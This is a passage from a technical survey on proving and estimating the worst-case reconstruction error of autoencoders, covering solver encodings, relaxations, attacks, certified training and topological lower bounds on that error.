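| Short sine, full cycle | 0.297 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Long sine, beginning | 0.422 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Long sine, middle | 0.297 | 0.214 | 0.083 |
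| Long sine, end | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.077 |
| ECG window 1, lower | 1.359 | 1.189 | 0.170 |
| ECG window 1, upper | 1.453 | 1.255 | 0.198 |
| ECG window 2, lower | 1.016 | 0.829 | 0.187 |
| ECG window 2, upper | 0.766 | 0.563 | 0.203 |
| ECG window 3, lower | 0.766 | 0.546 | 0.220 |
| ECG window 3, upper | 0.828 | 0.651 | 0.177 |
| ECG window 4, lower | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.179 |
| ECG window 4, upper | 1.078 | 0.908 | 0.170 |

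Sampling underestimated the worst-case error in all twelve cases, by 13% to 40%, and every difference was well above QUGA's margin of 0.025. Sampling for longer did not noticeably reduce these differences.

Much of this is because the worst inputs usually lay at a corner of the box, with the large error in a single coordinate of the output. A box in 35 dimensions has 2³⁵ corners, about 34 billion. Only about one in 34 billion points drawn uniformly from the box is on the same side of the centre as a given corner in all 35 coordinates, so random samples almost never come close to the worst corner. Sampling finds the error near the centre of the box but misses most of what the corner adds to it. That would also explain why the differences for ECG5000 all lie between 0.17 and 0.22, although the errors themselves vary by a factor of almost two.

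Random sampling is a weak baseline, though. A gradient attack uses the slope of the error to choose which way to move each coordinate, so it can move directly toward a corner. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared three gradient methods with the true maxima of networks for aircraft control. Each method had a median running time below 0.4 seconds. Many of the results were close to the true maximum, but some fell far short, and a gradient method cannot show which case has occurred. The comparison with sampling therefore probably exaggerates how much a solver helps in finding bad inputs. However, only the solver can provide an upper bound on the error.

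The ECG autoencoder's measured worst-case errors are at least three times the 0.25 that a network would have if it returned the average signal for every input in its box. By the triangle inequality, the autoencoder's output for each of these worst inputs must be about 0.5 or more away from the average signal. Böing and colleagues judged from the smooth outputs that the autoencoder removes noise very well, but its outputs for these inputs are not accurate copies of the clean heartbeat. On the sine waves, the plots and the measured errors agree. The output for the worst input was visibly less smooth at the beginning of the long wave, where the worst-case error was also highest.

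These results took a lot of computing time for such small networks. The plot of running times for the four sine segments extends to 75 minutes. Böing and colleagues stated that their approach could not yet handle standard image datasets such as MNIST, because Z3 is not specialised for neural networks, and called this one of the most urgent challenges for future work. In later experiments, Böing switched to Marabou, a solver built for neural networks.

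### Maximizing the error directly

Mixed-integer programming makes the binary search unnecessary. A mixed-integer program asks for the largest value of an expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable b that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU neuron is off or on. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the usual constraints for a neuron that receives v and outputs w, where v is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u:

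w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u·b, w ≤ v − l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last constraint becomes w ≤ v, and together with w ≥ v it forces w = v. If b = 0, the constraints w ≥ 0 and w ≤ 0 force w = 0.

To find the worst-case error in L∞, one can maximize x_j − y_j and y_j − x_j for each coordinate j and take the largest result. The toy network has two coordinates, so it needs four maximizations. The maxima are 1 for x₁ − y₁, 3 for y₁ − x₁, 3 for x₂ − y₂ and 1 for y₂ − x₂, so the worst-case error is exactly 3.

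The solver begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose maximum is at least as large as the true one. If that maximum does not correspond to a real run of the network, the solver splits the problem into a branch with b = 0 and a branch with b = 1. It drops a branch once its upper bound is no larger than an error the solver has already found. The largest error found so far is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the remaining branches give an upper bound, so a user who stops the solver early still has a valid guarantee.

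The limits l and u have a large effect on speed. In the toy network, v = x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2. With these limits, the first linear program for y₁ − x₁ already gives the correct maximum, 3. With the looser but still correct limits −10 and 10, it gives 11, and the solver has to branch. For larger networks, an over-approximation of the earlier layers can supply the limits. *FOMTools* (2026), which applies the same encoding to the worst-case performance of optimization algorithms, calls tight limits critical. It also reports that L1 and L∞ objectives keep the program linear, whereas the squared L2 distance requires a solver that handles quadratic expressions. L2 is therefore less of an obstacle here than for QUGA.

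*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) uses a mixed-integer program to maximize the error of networks that estimate hidden quantities from measurements. The program has to over-approximate the nonlinear formula that links those quantities to the measurements, so its result is only an upper bound on the largest error. For an autoencoder, the correct output is the input itself, so the program doesn't need such a formula and can compute the maximum exactly, apart from rounding.

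Strong and colleagues compared binary search with direct maximization on 360 problems. Each problem was to find the largest value of a linear function of a network's outputs, with a two-hour limit. A binary search that called Marabou solved 202. A version of Marabou with the maximization built in solved 223, and MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, solved 270. MIPVerify solved all 180 problems for networks with 32 to 128 ReLU neurons that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. On the 180 problems for collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons, MIPVerify solved 90 and the extended Marabou solved 97.

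Exact maximization was therefore possible in 2020 for networks much larger than QUGA's five-neuron autoencoders, but each of those problems had a single quantity to maximize. For an autoencoder of 784-pixel MNIST images, computing the L∞ worst-case error requires 1,568 separate maximizations, two per pixel, or one program with additional integer variables to select the worst pixel.

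## Faster bounds, and training that makes them tighter

For many purposes, an upper bound on the worst-case error is enough, and it is much faster to compute than the exact value. The fastest bounds are often far too high. Verifiers tighten them by splitting the problem into easier parts, and developers can train a network so that its fast bounds are tight.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that contains it. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a negative weight swaps its ends, and a ReLU neuron raises any negative end to zero.

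In the toy network, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and h lies between 0 and 2. The output y₁ = 2h then lies between 0 and 4, which puts x₁ − y₁ between −1 − 4 = −5 and 1 − 0 = 1. The second coordinate has the same limits with opposite signs. The interval bound on the worst-case error is therefore 5, although the true value is 3. The bound is too high because it combines x₁ = −1 with y₁ = 4, but y₁ reaches 4 only when x₁ = 1.

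This weakness is severe for reconstruction error. Suppose the region is a box that extends r to either side of its centre in every coordinate. Intervals treat every pairing of an input value with an output value as possible, and for any output value, some input value is at least r away. The interval bound can therefore never fall below r, the worst-case error of a constant map that returns the centre. For a network that copies its input perfectly, the bound is 2r.

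A classifier's specification avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the input once the user has fixed the region. The verifier only has to show that one score stays above the others, and a loose bound is enough if the margin is wide. Reconstruction error compares each input with its own output, so a useful method has to track how the two vary together. The result is also a number rather than a yes or no, so any looseness in the method raises the bound.

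### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line from its value at l to its value at u. Together, the three inequalities form a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. A mixed-integer solver starts from the same triangle when it lets the on-or-off variable take fractional values.

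In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. This gives

y₁ − x₁ = 2h − x₁ ≤ 2 − x₂ ≤ 3,

which is the exact maximum. The two x₁ terms have cancelled, which is impossible with intervals.

Linear relaxation is not always exact, as we can see from a network that copies its one input perfectly:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For positive x, the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0. For negative x, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. The output is x in both cases, so the worst-case error on [−1, 1] is 0.

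With intervals, both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1 and the error bound is 2. With linear relaxation, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least 0 and at least −x. For x ≥ 0, this gives

f(x) − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0 − x = (1 − x)/2,

and for x ≤ 0 it gives

f(x) − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (−x) − x = (x + 1)/2.

Both expressions reach their maximum of 0.5 at x = 0. By symmetry, x − f(x) has the same bound, so linear relaxation proves a worst-case error of at most 0.5.

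To save time, many tools replace the two lower limits with a single line, h ≥ αz, whose slope α is between 0 and 1. In this example, using the same α for both neurons gives a bound of 0.5 + |α − 0.5|, which is 1 if α is 0 or 1, and 0.5 if α is 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes.

The remaining error disappears if we split the region at x = 0. On each half, both neurons have a fixed state, so the relaxation is exact and the bound is 0.

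| Method | Proved bound on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation, full triangle or lower slope 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation after splitting on the sign of x | 0 |

Splitting helps intervals much less. On each half, the interval bound still counts every pairing of an input with an output, so it is 1. To prove a bound of 0.1 with intervals, we would have to cut [−1, 1] into 20 pieces. For a perfect copy of 35 inputs, the same method would need 20³⁵ boxes.

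Standard verification tools are designed to check properties of the output alone, but a network can be modified to include the input in its output. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, that compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. The file format could not express this comparison, so the benchmark's designers added a skip connection, which carries the input past the other layers to the output. For an autoencoder, the same change produces a network that computes f(x) − x, and the verifier must then show that every output lies between −ε and ε. However, an interval method applied to this network still treats x and f(x) as independent.

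### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound automates the splitting, much as a mixed-integer solver does. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for ReLU networks. Applied to reconstruction error, it splits the problem on whether a neuron is on or off, and keeps splitting until the error bound for every subproblem is at most ε. If every neuron in a subproblem is fixed and the error can still exceed ε, the property is false.

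In the identity example with ε = 0.1, the first bound of 0.5 is too high. Splitting once produces two subproblems, each with a bound of 0, which completes the proof. In the worst case, the procedure must still visit every activation pattern. It saves time when a bound closes a subproblem early, because one calculation covers all the patterns inside it.

Ren and colleagues skip some of these calculations by fixing several neurons at once, instead of one at a time, and then searching backwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. This works because the bounds usually keep improving along any sequence of splits. A second version uses the rate of improvement to predict that point. On 500 problems with MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the methods reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%. All of these problems concerned classifiers, and the savings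 may differ for a worst-case error with hundreds of output coordinates.

### A bound from the Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its output can change. It is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for all x and x′. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction error then grows at most 1 + L times as fast as the input moves. Over the ball of radius r around x*, this gives

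wce ≤ ‖x* − f(x*)‖ + (1 + L)r.

The toy network has L = 4 in L∞ and zero error at the centre of its square, so with r = 1 the bound is 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. The identity network has L = 1, so its bound is 2. Both bounds equal the interval bounds.

The factor 1 + L accounts for the input and output moving in opposite directions, but a good autoencoder's output moves with its input. A better bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference x − f(x). This constant is 3 for the toy network and 0 for the identity network, and it gives the exact worst-case error in both cases. It is hard to compute exactly for a larger network, and multiplying bounds for the separate layers can give a very loose result.

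### What over-approximation can deliver

Abstract interpretation methods track sets of possible values through a program. Interval propagation is the simplest example. Böing used exact solvers in his experiments, but abstract interpretation can also guarantee a limit on the worst-case error. If the method is sound, every bound it produces is a valid upper bound, so a proven bound of 0.5 is enough for a user who needs the error to stay below 0.6.

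However, abstract interpretation does not supply a witness, an actual input with a large error. In the identity example, linear relaxation gives its highest value at x = 0, where the network makes no error. A bound above the user's limit is therefore inconclusive. Given enough time, branch-and-bound can determine whether the error exceeds the limit, and a search for a witness may do so sooner.

Squared L2 error needs a different relaxation because it is not linear. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, describe each ReLU neuron with the conditions

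h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) ≤ 0.

A number h equals ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) ≤ 0. The first two conditions make h at least as large as ReLU(z), and the third rules out anything larger. Semidefinite programming can compute an upper bound on the worst-case error under quadratic conditions like these, but the usual solvers would have needed about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues built a solver whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It can also be stopped at any time and still give a valid bound.

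Dathathri and colleagues tested it on a decoder with about 10,000 neurons, from a variational autoencoder for MNIST. The encoder represents each image by a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension of the compressed code. They tried to prove that all codes near the mean decode to images within a squared error of 40.97 from the original, which is the median squared distance between a digit and the nearest digit with a different label. They could verify half of the images when each coordinate of the code moved by up to about 0.5 standard deviations, whereas interval propagation could do this only up to about 0.01.

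This specification keeps the original image fixed while the code varies, so it avoids the difficulty of comparing an output with a changing input. But it covers only the decoder, and a small change to an image could shift the encoder's output by more than the proof allows.

### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the error and brings it back if it leaves the region. The largest error it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

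Such an attack can fail even on the toy network. If the search starts where x₁ > x₂ and takes small steps, it moves to the corner (1, −1) and finds the true maximum error of 3. If it starts where x₁ < x₂, the neuron is off and the error is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The search then moves to an edge of the square and stops at an error of 1, since no small step from there increases the error. Half of all starting points lead to each result. A few random restarts would solve this problem, but a large network can have many more places where the search stops below the true maximum.

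Researchers rarely know the true maximum error of a real autoencoder, but comparing attacks shows that some miss much larger errors. Xu and colleagues used two attacks on variational autoencoders. The first searches for the input change that most alters the encoder's output distribution, and the second for the change that moves the reconstruction furthest from the original image. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the first attack produced a mean squared error of 0.0154 and the second 0.0386. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255, the first produced 0.0173 and the second 0.0093. Neither attack is reliably stronger, and one attack can find less than half the error that another does.

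In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues attacked FIRE, a variational autoencoder that predicts the properties of a wireless channel. They measured its accuracy as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. After standard training, the ratio was 17.79 dB without an attack. An attack that could change the input by 15% of its average amplitude reduced this to 5.35 dB, but one that could change it by 20% reduced it only to 14.32 dB. Every change allowed under the first limit is also allowed under the second. If both results come from the same network, as the identical starting accuracy suggests, the second attack missed a change that causes roughly eight times the squared error of the one it found. The attack has to use one change for all inputs, which makes it weaker than an attack tailored to each input.

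At the other extreme, an attack can come close to the proved limit. In the decoder experiments by Dathathri and colleagues, when the allowed changes to the code were small, gradient attacks and proofs nearly agreed on the share of images that were safe. This agreement shows that the attack found nearly all the unsafe images, but establishing it requires a proof as well as an attack.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

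The 2025 edition of the annual verification competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, included networks with as few as about 100 parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts) and as many as 138 million. The largest was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. Its verification problems allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The regular track included classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. By comparison, the autoencoders in the QUGA experiments had 390 parameters.

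These are the sizes of the networks that people entered, and a tool may solve only some of the problems for a given network. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region, the number of neurons that can switch on or off inside it, and how the developer trained the network. Some of the larger networks had only a few inputs that could vary. For example, the networks that generate images of a road from a chosen distance had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

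α,β-CROWN won the competition. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, runs on graphics processors, and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines the logical search of an SMT solver with over-approximation.

None of the 25 benchmarks is listed as having an autoencoder or a reconstruction task, but a few come close. One checks whether a network that predicts positions in a database has limited prediction error, by giving a permitted output range for each input range. The image generators must produce a vehicle at approximately the distance specified in the input. An autoencoder with a skip connection would fit the competition's format, which allows a counterexample to violate any one of many conditions. The competition results therefore make it plausible that current tools could handle much larger autoencoders than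 QUGA did, but they do not measure how tight the resulting error bounds would be.

### Training for fewer affine pieces

Böing tried to speed up exact verification by changing the autoencoder instead of the solver. His training method adds a penalty, fctdist ("function distance"), that encourages neighbouring affine pieces to compute similar functions.

At a training input x, let the network compute Ux + B, where U is a matrix and B is a list of constants. Find the k nearest other affine pieces and write their functions as Uᵢx + Bᵢ. The penalty is

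fctdist(x, λ) = (λ/k) Σᵢ (‖Uᵢ − U‖_F + ‖Bᵢ − B‖₂),

where the sum runs over the k pieces. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes the sum of this penalty and the squared reconstruction error.

For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. At x = 0.3, it computes x, so U = 1 and B = 0. The piece to the left computes 0, so its slope differs by 1 and its constant by 0. The piece to the right computes 1, so its slope and constant both differ by 1. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the penalty is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The penalty would be zero if the network computed the same affine function on all three pieces.

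The method finds the nearest pieces by calculating the distance from x to the border where each neuron switches on or off. Crossing one border changes the affine function only by that neuron's contribution, so the penalty weakens neurons that switch near the training data. In a two-input example, Böing sampled 3,000 points and found 110 different affine functions with the penalty and 430 without it.

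He then measured verification times on noisy sine curves, using autoencoders with 100 to 200 ReLU neurons. For each setting, he trained ten networks and ran the solver ten times on each. The largest average speed-up was 16-fold for worst-case error and 21-fold for ε-δ robustness. Verification time and the estimated number of nearby affine pieces grew quickly with network size under normal training, but much more slowly with the penalty.

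Böing also compared training methods on five real collections of time series, including sensor readings from a robot and heart recordings. Autoencoders trained with fctdist were about twice as robust as those trained with other methods, and in most cases their worst-case errors were among the lowest. Fctdist was also the only method for which every verification run succeeded. But none of these networks provably removed noise, because when the change in output was limited to 0.1, the tolerated change in input was always smaller than 0.1.

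Dropout had the opposite effect on verification. It randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Networks trained with dropout had by far the most affine pieces near the reference signals, and many runs exceeded the 300-second time limit. Penalizing large weights also led to failed runs, which Böing attributes to numerical errors in the solver when weights became very small. Surprisingly, a method that pushes the borders between pieces away from the training data did not reduce the number of nearby pieces.

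In principle, a very strong fctdist penalty would turn the autoencoder into a single affine function. Verification would then be easy, but the network could no longer represent curved patterns in the data. Böing trained three kinds of classifier on the compressed data and found no significant loss at the penalty strengths he used. He also suggests that over-approximation should be tighter on these simpler networks, though he did not test this.

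Even with a good training method, each network needs its own verification, because a proof for one is weak evidence about another that differs only in its random starting weights. In a separate experiment, Böing trained autoencoders to remove different amounts of noise, with ten networks for each amount. Average robustness rose with the amount of noise, but networks trained in the same way differed substantially. Verification times varied for a different reason, since repeated runs of the solver on a single network varied as much as runs on different networks.

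### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses gradient attacks to generate difficult inputs and trains the network on them. Böing describes two versions for autoencoders. The first directly targets worst-case error by training the network to reconstruct the altered input x̃, minimizing ‖x̃ − f(x̃)‖₂². The second trains the network to undo the attack by reconstructing the original input x from x̃, minimizing ‖x − f(x̃)‖₂².

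Böing reports that adversarial training substantially reduced worst-case errors on every dataset, regardless of the attack used to generate the inputs. It also reduced reconstruction errors in general. He gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Xu and colleagues report that adversarial training of variational autoencoders on MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, reduced the largest average error found by an attack by 88%, but the proved upper bound by only 55%. The true worst-case error may be close to the error the attack found, but the verifier cannot prove this. Certified training addresses this problem by minimizing an upper bound on the error instead of the error an attack finds.

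### Certified training of variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder draws each coordinate of its code from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that the encoder outputs. The decoder is deterministic. Normal distributions have no upper or lower limit, so a guarantee that covers every possible draw would usually be useless.

In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) proposed a guarantee that, for every input in a region, the squared reconstruction error averaged over random draws is at most a threshold. This is close to worst-case error, since it compares each input with its own reconstruction and takes the worst input in the region. They offered the specification as an example of what their general method could express, but their experiments were on other kinds of random networks.

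CIVET (certified interval variational autoencoder training), the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Let M be the error of an output, and let δ be a small probability such as 0.05. For each input, consider the smallest number t for which

P(M ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The worst-case error is the largest such t over all inputs in the region. With δ = 0.05, every input in the region has an error within the bound on at least 95% of random draws. This is stronger than a guarantee for 95% of inputs, but any input may still exceed the bound on up to 5% of draws.

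A bound on the expected error also gives a high-probability bound. If the expected error is at most t, Markov's inequality implies that the error exceeds t/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this gives a 95% bound of 20t. However, a 95% bound does not limit the expected error, because the errors on the remaining 5% of draws could be very large.

CIVET removes the randomness by choosing a support set S, a set of codes that contains the random code with probability at least 1 − δ for every input in the region. The central theorem states that

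worst-case error ≤ max { M(decoder(z)) : z ∈ S }.

For any input, the error is at most its maximum over S with probability at least 1 − δ, because the code lies in S with at least that probability. This reduces bounding the error of a random network to bounding a deterministic decoder over a set, which interval propagation can do.

To find S, CIVET first uses interval propagation to bound the encoder's means and standard deviations. It then builds a box wide enough to contain the required probability under the worst-case distributions, which have the largest standard deviation and a mean at either end of its range. In Xu and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the mean lies between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation between 1 and 2. For 95% probability, the interval runs from −3.54 to 4.54.

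The box gets wider as the code gains dimensions, because all of them must stay within their limits at once. The MNIST network's code has 32 dimensions, so each must stay within its limits with probability 0.95^(1/32), or about 99.84%. Even with a known mean and standard deviation, the interval for each dimension would extend about 3.2 standard deviations to either side, compared with 1.96 for a one-dimensional code.

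During training, CIVET propagates three boxes through the decoder, with δ equal to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, and adds their error bounds with weights of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. This gives more influence to the codes that occur most often. The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the bound.

The table shows mean squared errors relative to the original image, averaged over the test images. The attack column gives the higher result of the two attacks, and the proved bounds use δ = 0.05.

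| Data and largest pixel change | Training | Unaltered images | Strongest attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
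| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET has the lowest proved bound in every case, and its bounds are close to the errors the attacks found. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, the strongest attack reached 88% of the proved bound for CIVET, compared with 61% for standard training and 16% for adversarial training. The remaining gap could come from a weak attack, a loose bound or both.

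The proved bounds exaggerate CIVET's advantage, because the verifier used interval propagation and CIVET had trained its networks to have tight bounds under that method. The other networks may be better than their bounds suggest. The attack results are a fairer comparison with adversarial training, and they show a much smaller lead for CIVET.

On CIFAR-10, CIVET raised the error on unaltered images by about half compared with standard training and increased training time from 45 minutes to 296. Using only one box reduced the time to 86 minutes but increased the proved bound from 0.0153 to 0.0219. An earlier approach limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder and fixes the standard deviations of the code. CIVET achieved lower proved bounds than this approach on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the earlier approach's bound was slightly lower, at 0.0486 compared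 with 0.0507 for a CIVET network of the same size.

CIVET measures the error from the original image, but we can convert its bounds into bounds on the worst-case error by taking square roots and applying the triangle inequality. For an MNIST image with a proved bound of 0.0089, the square root is about 0.094. Changing every pixel by up to 0.1 moves the input by a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.1. The altered image is therefore at most 0.194 from its reconstruction, so its mean squared error is at most about 0.038. This is more than four times the original bound, and most of the increase comes from the size of the region.

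## How the choice of region limits the worst-case error

If a region contains a ball of radius r, every autoencoder whose bottleneck is narrower than its input has a worst-case error of at least r over that region. Better training cannot lower this bound. The choice of region therefore determines how informative a network's worst-case error can be.

### Why the bottleneck sets a floor

Suppose the encoder turns N inputs into k code values, with k smaller than N, and the region contains the ball of radius r around a centre c. The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, which implies that a continuous encoder gives the same code to some pair of opposite points on the surface of the ball.

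When an encoder compresses two input values into one code value, some pair of opposite points on the edge of a square must have the same code. Suppose we walk around the edge and, at each point, subtract the opposite point's code from the current point's code. After half a circuit, the two points have swapped places, so the difference has changed sign. Because the difference changes continuously, it must have been zero somewhere along the way.

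The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Some opposite points c + v and c − v, with ‖v‖ = r, have the same code.
2. The decoder works only from the code, so it returns the same output y for both.
3. The two points are 2r apart, so the triangle inequality gives 2r ≤ ‖(c + v) − y‖ + ‖y − (c − v)‖. The two errors add up to at least 2r, and at least one of them is therefore r or more.

In the toy network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are such a pair. Both have code 0 and output (0, 0), so each has an error of 1. The network's true worst-case error is 3, so a network can do much worse than the lower bound, but the constant map that returns c achieves it.

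This argument comes from approximation theory. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, introduced the manifold width of a set, the lowest worst-case error that a continuous encoder and decoder with a given number of code values can approach. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, gives a short proof of the lower bound and credits the idea to DeVore, Howard and Micchelli. The bound requires continuity. Without it, a single number could encode any input, because, as Siegel notes, a space-filling curve passes through every point of a region. ReLU networks are continuous, so the bound applies to them.

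### What the floor means for boxes

A box with equal sides is a ball in L∞ distance, so the constant map that returns its centre has a worst-case error of r, half the length of a side. No autoencoder whose bottleneck is narrower than its input can have a lower worst-case error on that box. With 35 inputs, for example, a network could copy 34 of them perfectly and return the central value for the last one, and its worst-case error would still be r.

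The heartbeat boxes that Böing and colleagues used have a margin of 0.25, so no autoencoder with a bottleneck can have a worst-case error below 0.25 on them. The trained network's worst-case errors, 0.766 to 1.453, are all well above this bound, so a constant map would have a lower worst-case error on every box.

Böing later compared training methods on boxes with a margin of 0.1. The average worst-case errors were roughly 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a constant map would have had an error of 0.1. When the network reconstructs a signal well, the worst-case error around that signal approaches the floor as the output becomes less sensitive to the input. A low worst-case error on a small box can therefore mean that the network is nearly constant there. This may partly explain why the fctdist penalty improved both robustness and worst-case error.

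Other distances leave some room for improvement. Siegel proves that, over a box extending r to either side of its centre, the lowest possible worst-case error is r(N − k) in L1 and r√(N − k) in L2. For 35 inputs, five code values and a margin of 0.25, this gives:

| Distance | Constant map | Best possible autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L2 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| L1 | 8.75 | 7.50 |

Even in L2, the best autoencoder improves on the constant map by only 7%. It can do this without learning anything about the data, by copying any five inputs and returning the central value for the others.

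Unequal sides make a bigger difference. The proof uses only k + 1 directions, one more than the bottleneck has dimensions, so the lower bound on the error is high only if the region is wide in at least that many directions. Suppose five of the 35 measurements vary by up to 1 on either side of the centre and the other 30 by up to 0.1. A constant map has a worst-case error of at least 1, but a network with five code values can copy the five most variable measurements and reduce the error to 0.1. On this box, a network can therefore lower its worst-case error by preserving what varies.

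### The conflict with denoising

Böing's proof about a noisy sine curve shows the difficulty with equal-sided boxes. For every input within 0.288 of the clean curve, the output is within 0.1 of the network's reconstruction of that curve. Because the outputs can vary so much less than the inputs, some inputs in the box must have large reconstruction errors.

Any two opposite points on the surface of the box differ by 2 × 0.288 = 0.576 in at least one coordinate. Their outputs are at most 0.2 apart, so their errors add up to at least 0.376, and one of them is at least 0.188. If the bottleneck is narrower than the 30 inputs, some opposite pair has exactly the same output, and the lower bound on the worst-case error rises to 0.288.

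A perfect denoiser has a worst-case error of exactly 0.288, and so does a network that copies 29 of the 30 measurements, noise included, and returns the clean value for the last one. The worst-case error therefore cannot distinguish a network that removes all the noise from one that removes almost none. The average error would also be misleading, because it would be lower for the network that copies the noise.

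No autoencoder with a bottleneck can achieve a worst-case error below 0.288 on this box. For denoising, the distance from the output to the clean signal remains the better specification.

### A limit instead of a ranking

Böing and colleagues have a good defence of their measure, which they modelled on hardware and software verification. The aim there is to show that a system "stays within its design parameters". If later equipment can tolerate an error of 0.9, an engineer needs a proof that the network's error never exceeds 0.9. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that a constant map would also pass.

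The floor then shows whether a requirement is achievable. On a heartbeat box with a margin of 0.25, a limit of 0.2 is impossible to meet, but a limit of 0.9 is meaningful. Three of the eight heartbeat results are below 0.9 and five are above it, even after allowing for the solver's margin of 0.025. A separate test is still needed to show that the network does something useful.

A region made of several boxes can provide part of that test. Suppose two boxes have the same margin r and their centres are D apart in L∞. Any constant map has a worst-case error of at least D/2 + r. If the boxes do not touch, a network whose code is a single number can identify which box an input is in and return that box's centre, which gives a worst-case error of r. The network has to tell the boxes apart to reach this error, but it does not have to preserve any differences within them.

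A low enough worst-case error can also prove that the network keeps the two groups separate. If the worst-case error is w, every output lies within r + w of the centre of its input's box, so outputs from different boxes cannot coincide if the distance D between the centres is greater than 2(r + w). Since w is at least r, this argument works only if the centres are more than 4r apart. For the heartbeat boxes, this means the two average signals must differ by more than 1.0 at some time step. Böing and colleagues could guarantee separation only in the last of their four time windows.

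### When the data form a closed loop

Real data rarely fill a box. The manifold hypothesis is that they lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input. A region that follows this surface might contain no ball large enough to force a high worst-case error, but the shape of the surface can also set a lower bound on that error.

A recording of one full period of a sine wave can start at any point in the cycle, and that starting point is the only number needed to describe it. But moving the starting point through a full cycle produces the original recording again, so the possible recordings form a closed loop. A continuous encoder whose code is a single number cannot give every recording on that loop a different code.

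In *Why should autoencoders work?*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) turn this observation into a bound. For a smooth, closed k-dimensional manifold without edges, every continuous autoencoder with k code values has a worst-case L2 error of at least the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. An autoencoder with one code value therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1 on this circle, which is the same error as mapping every point to the centre.

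Kvalheim and Sontag also prove that an autoencoder can have arbitrarily small error everywhere except on an arbitrarily small part of the manifold. That part can avoid any finite set of training points, so the average error can approach zero while the worst-case error stays above the manifold's reach.

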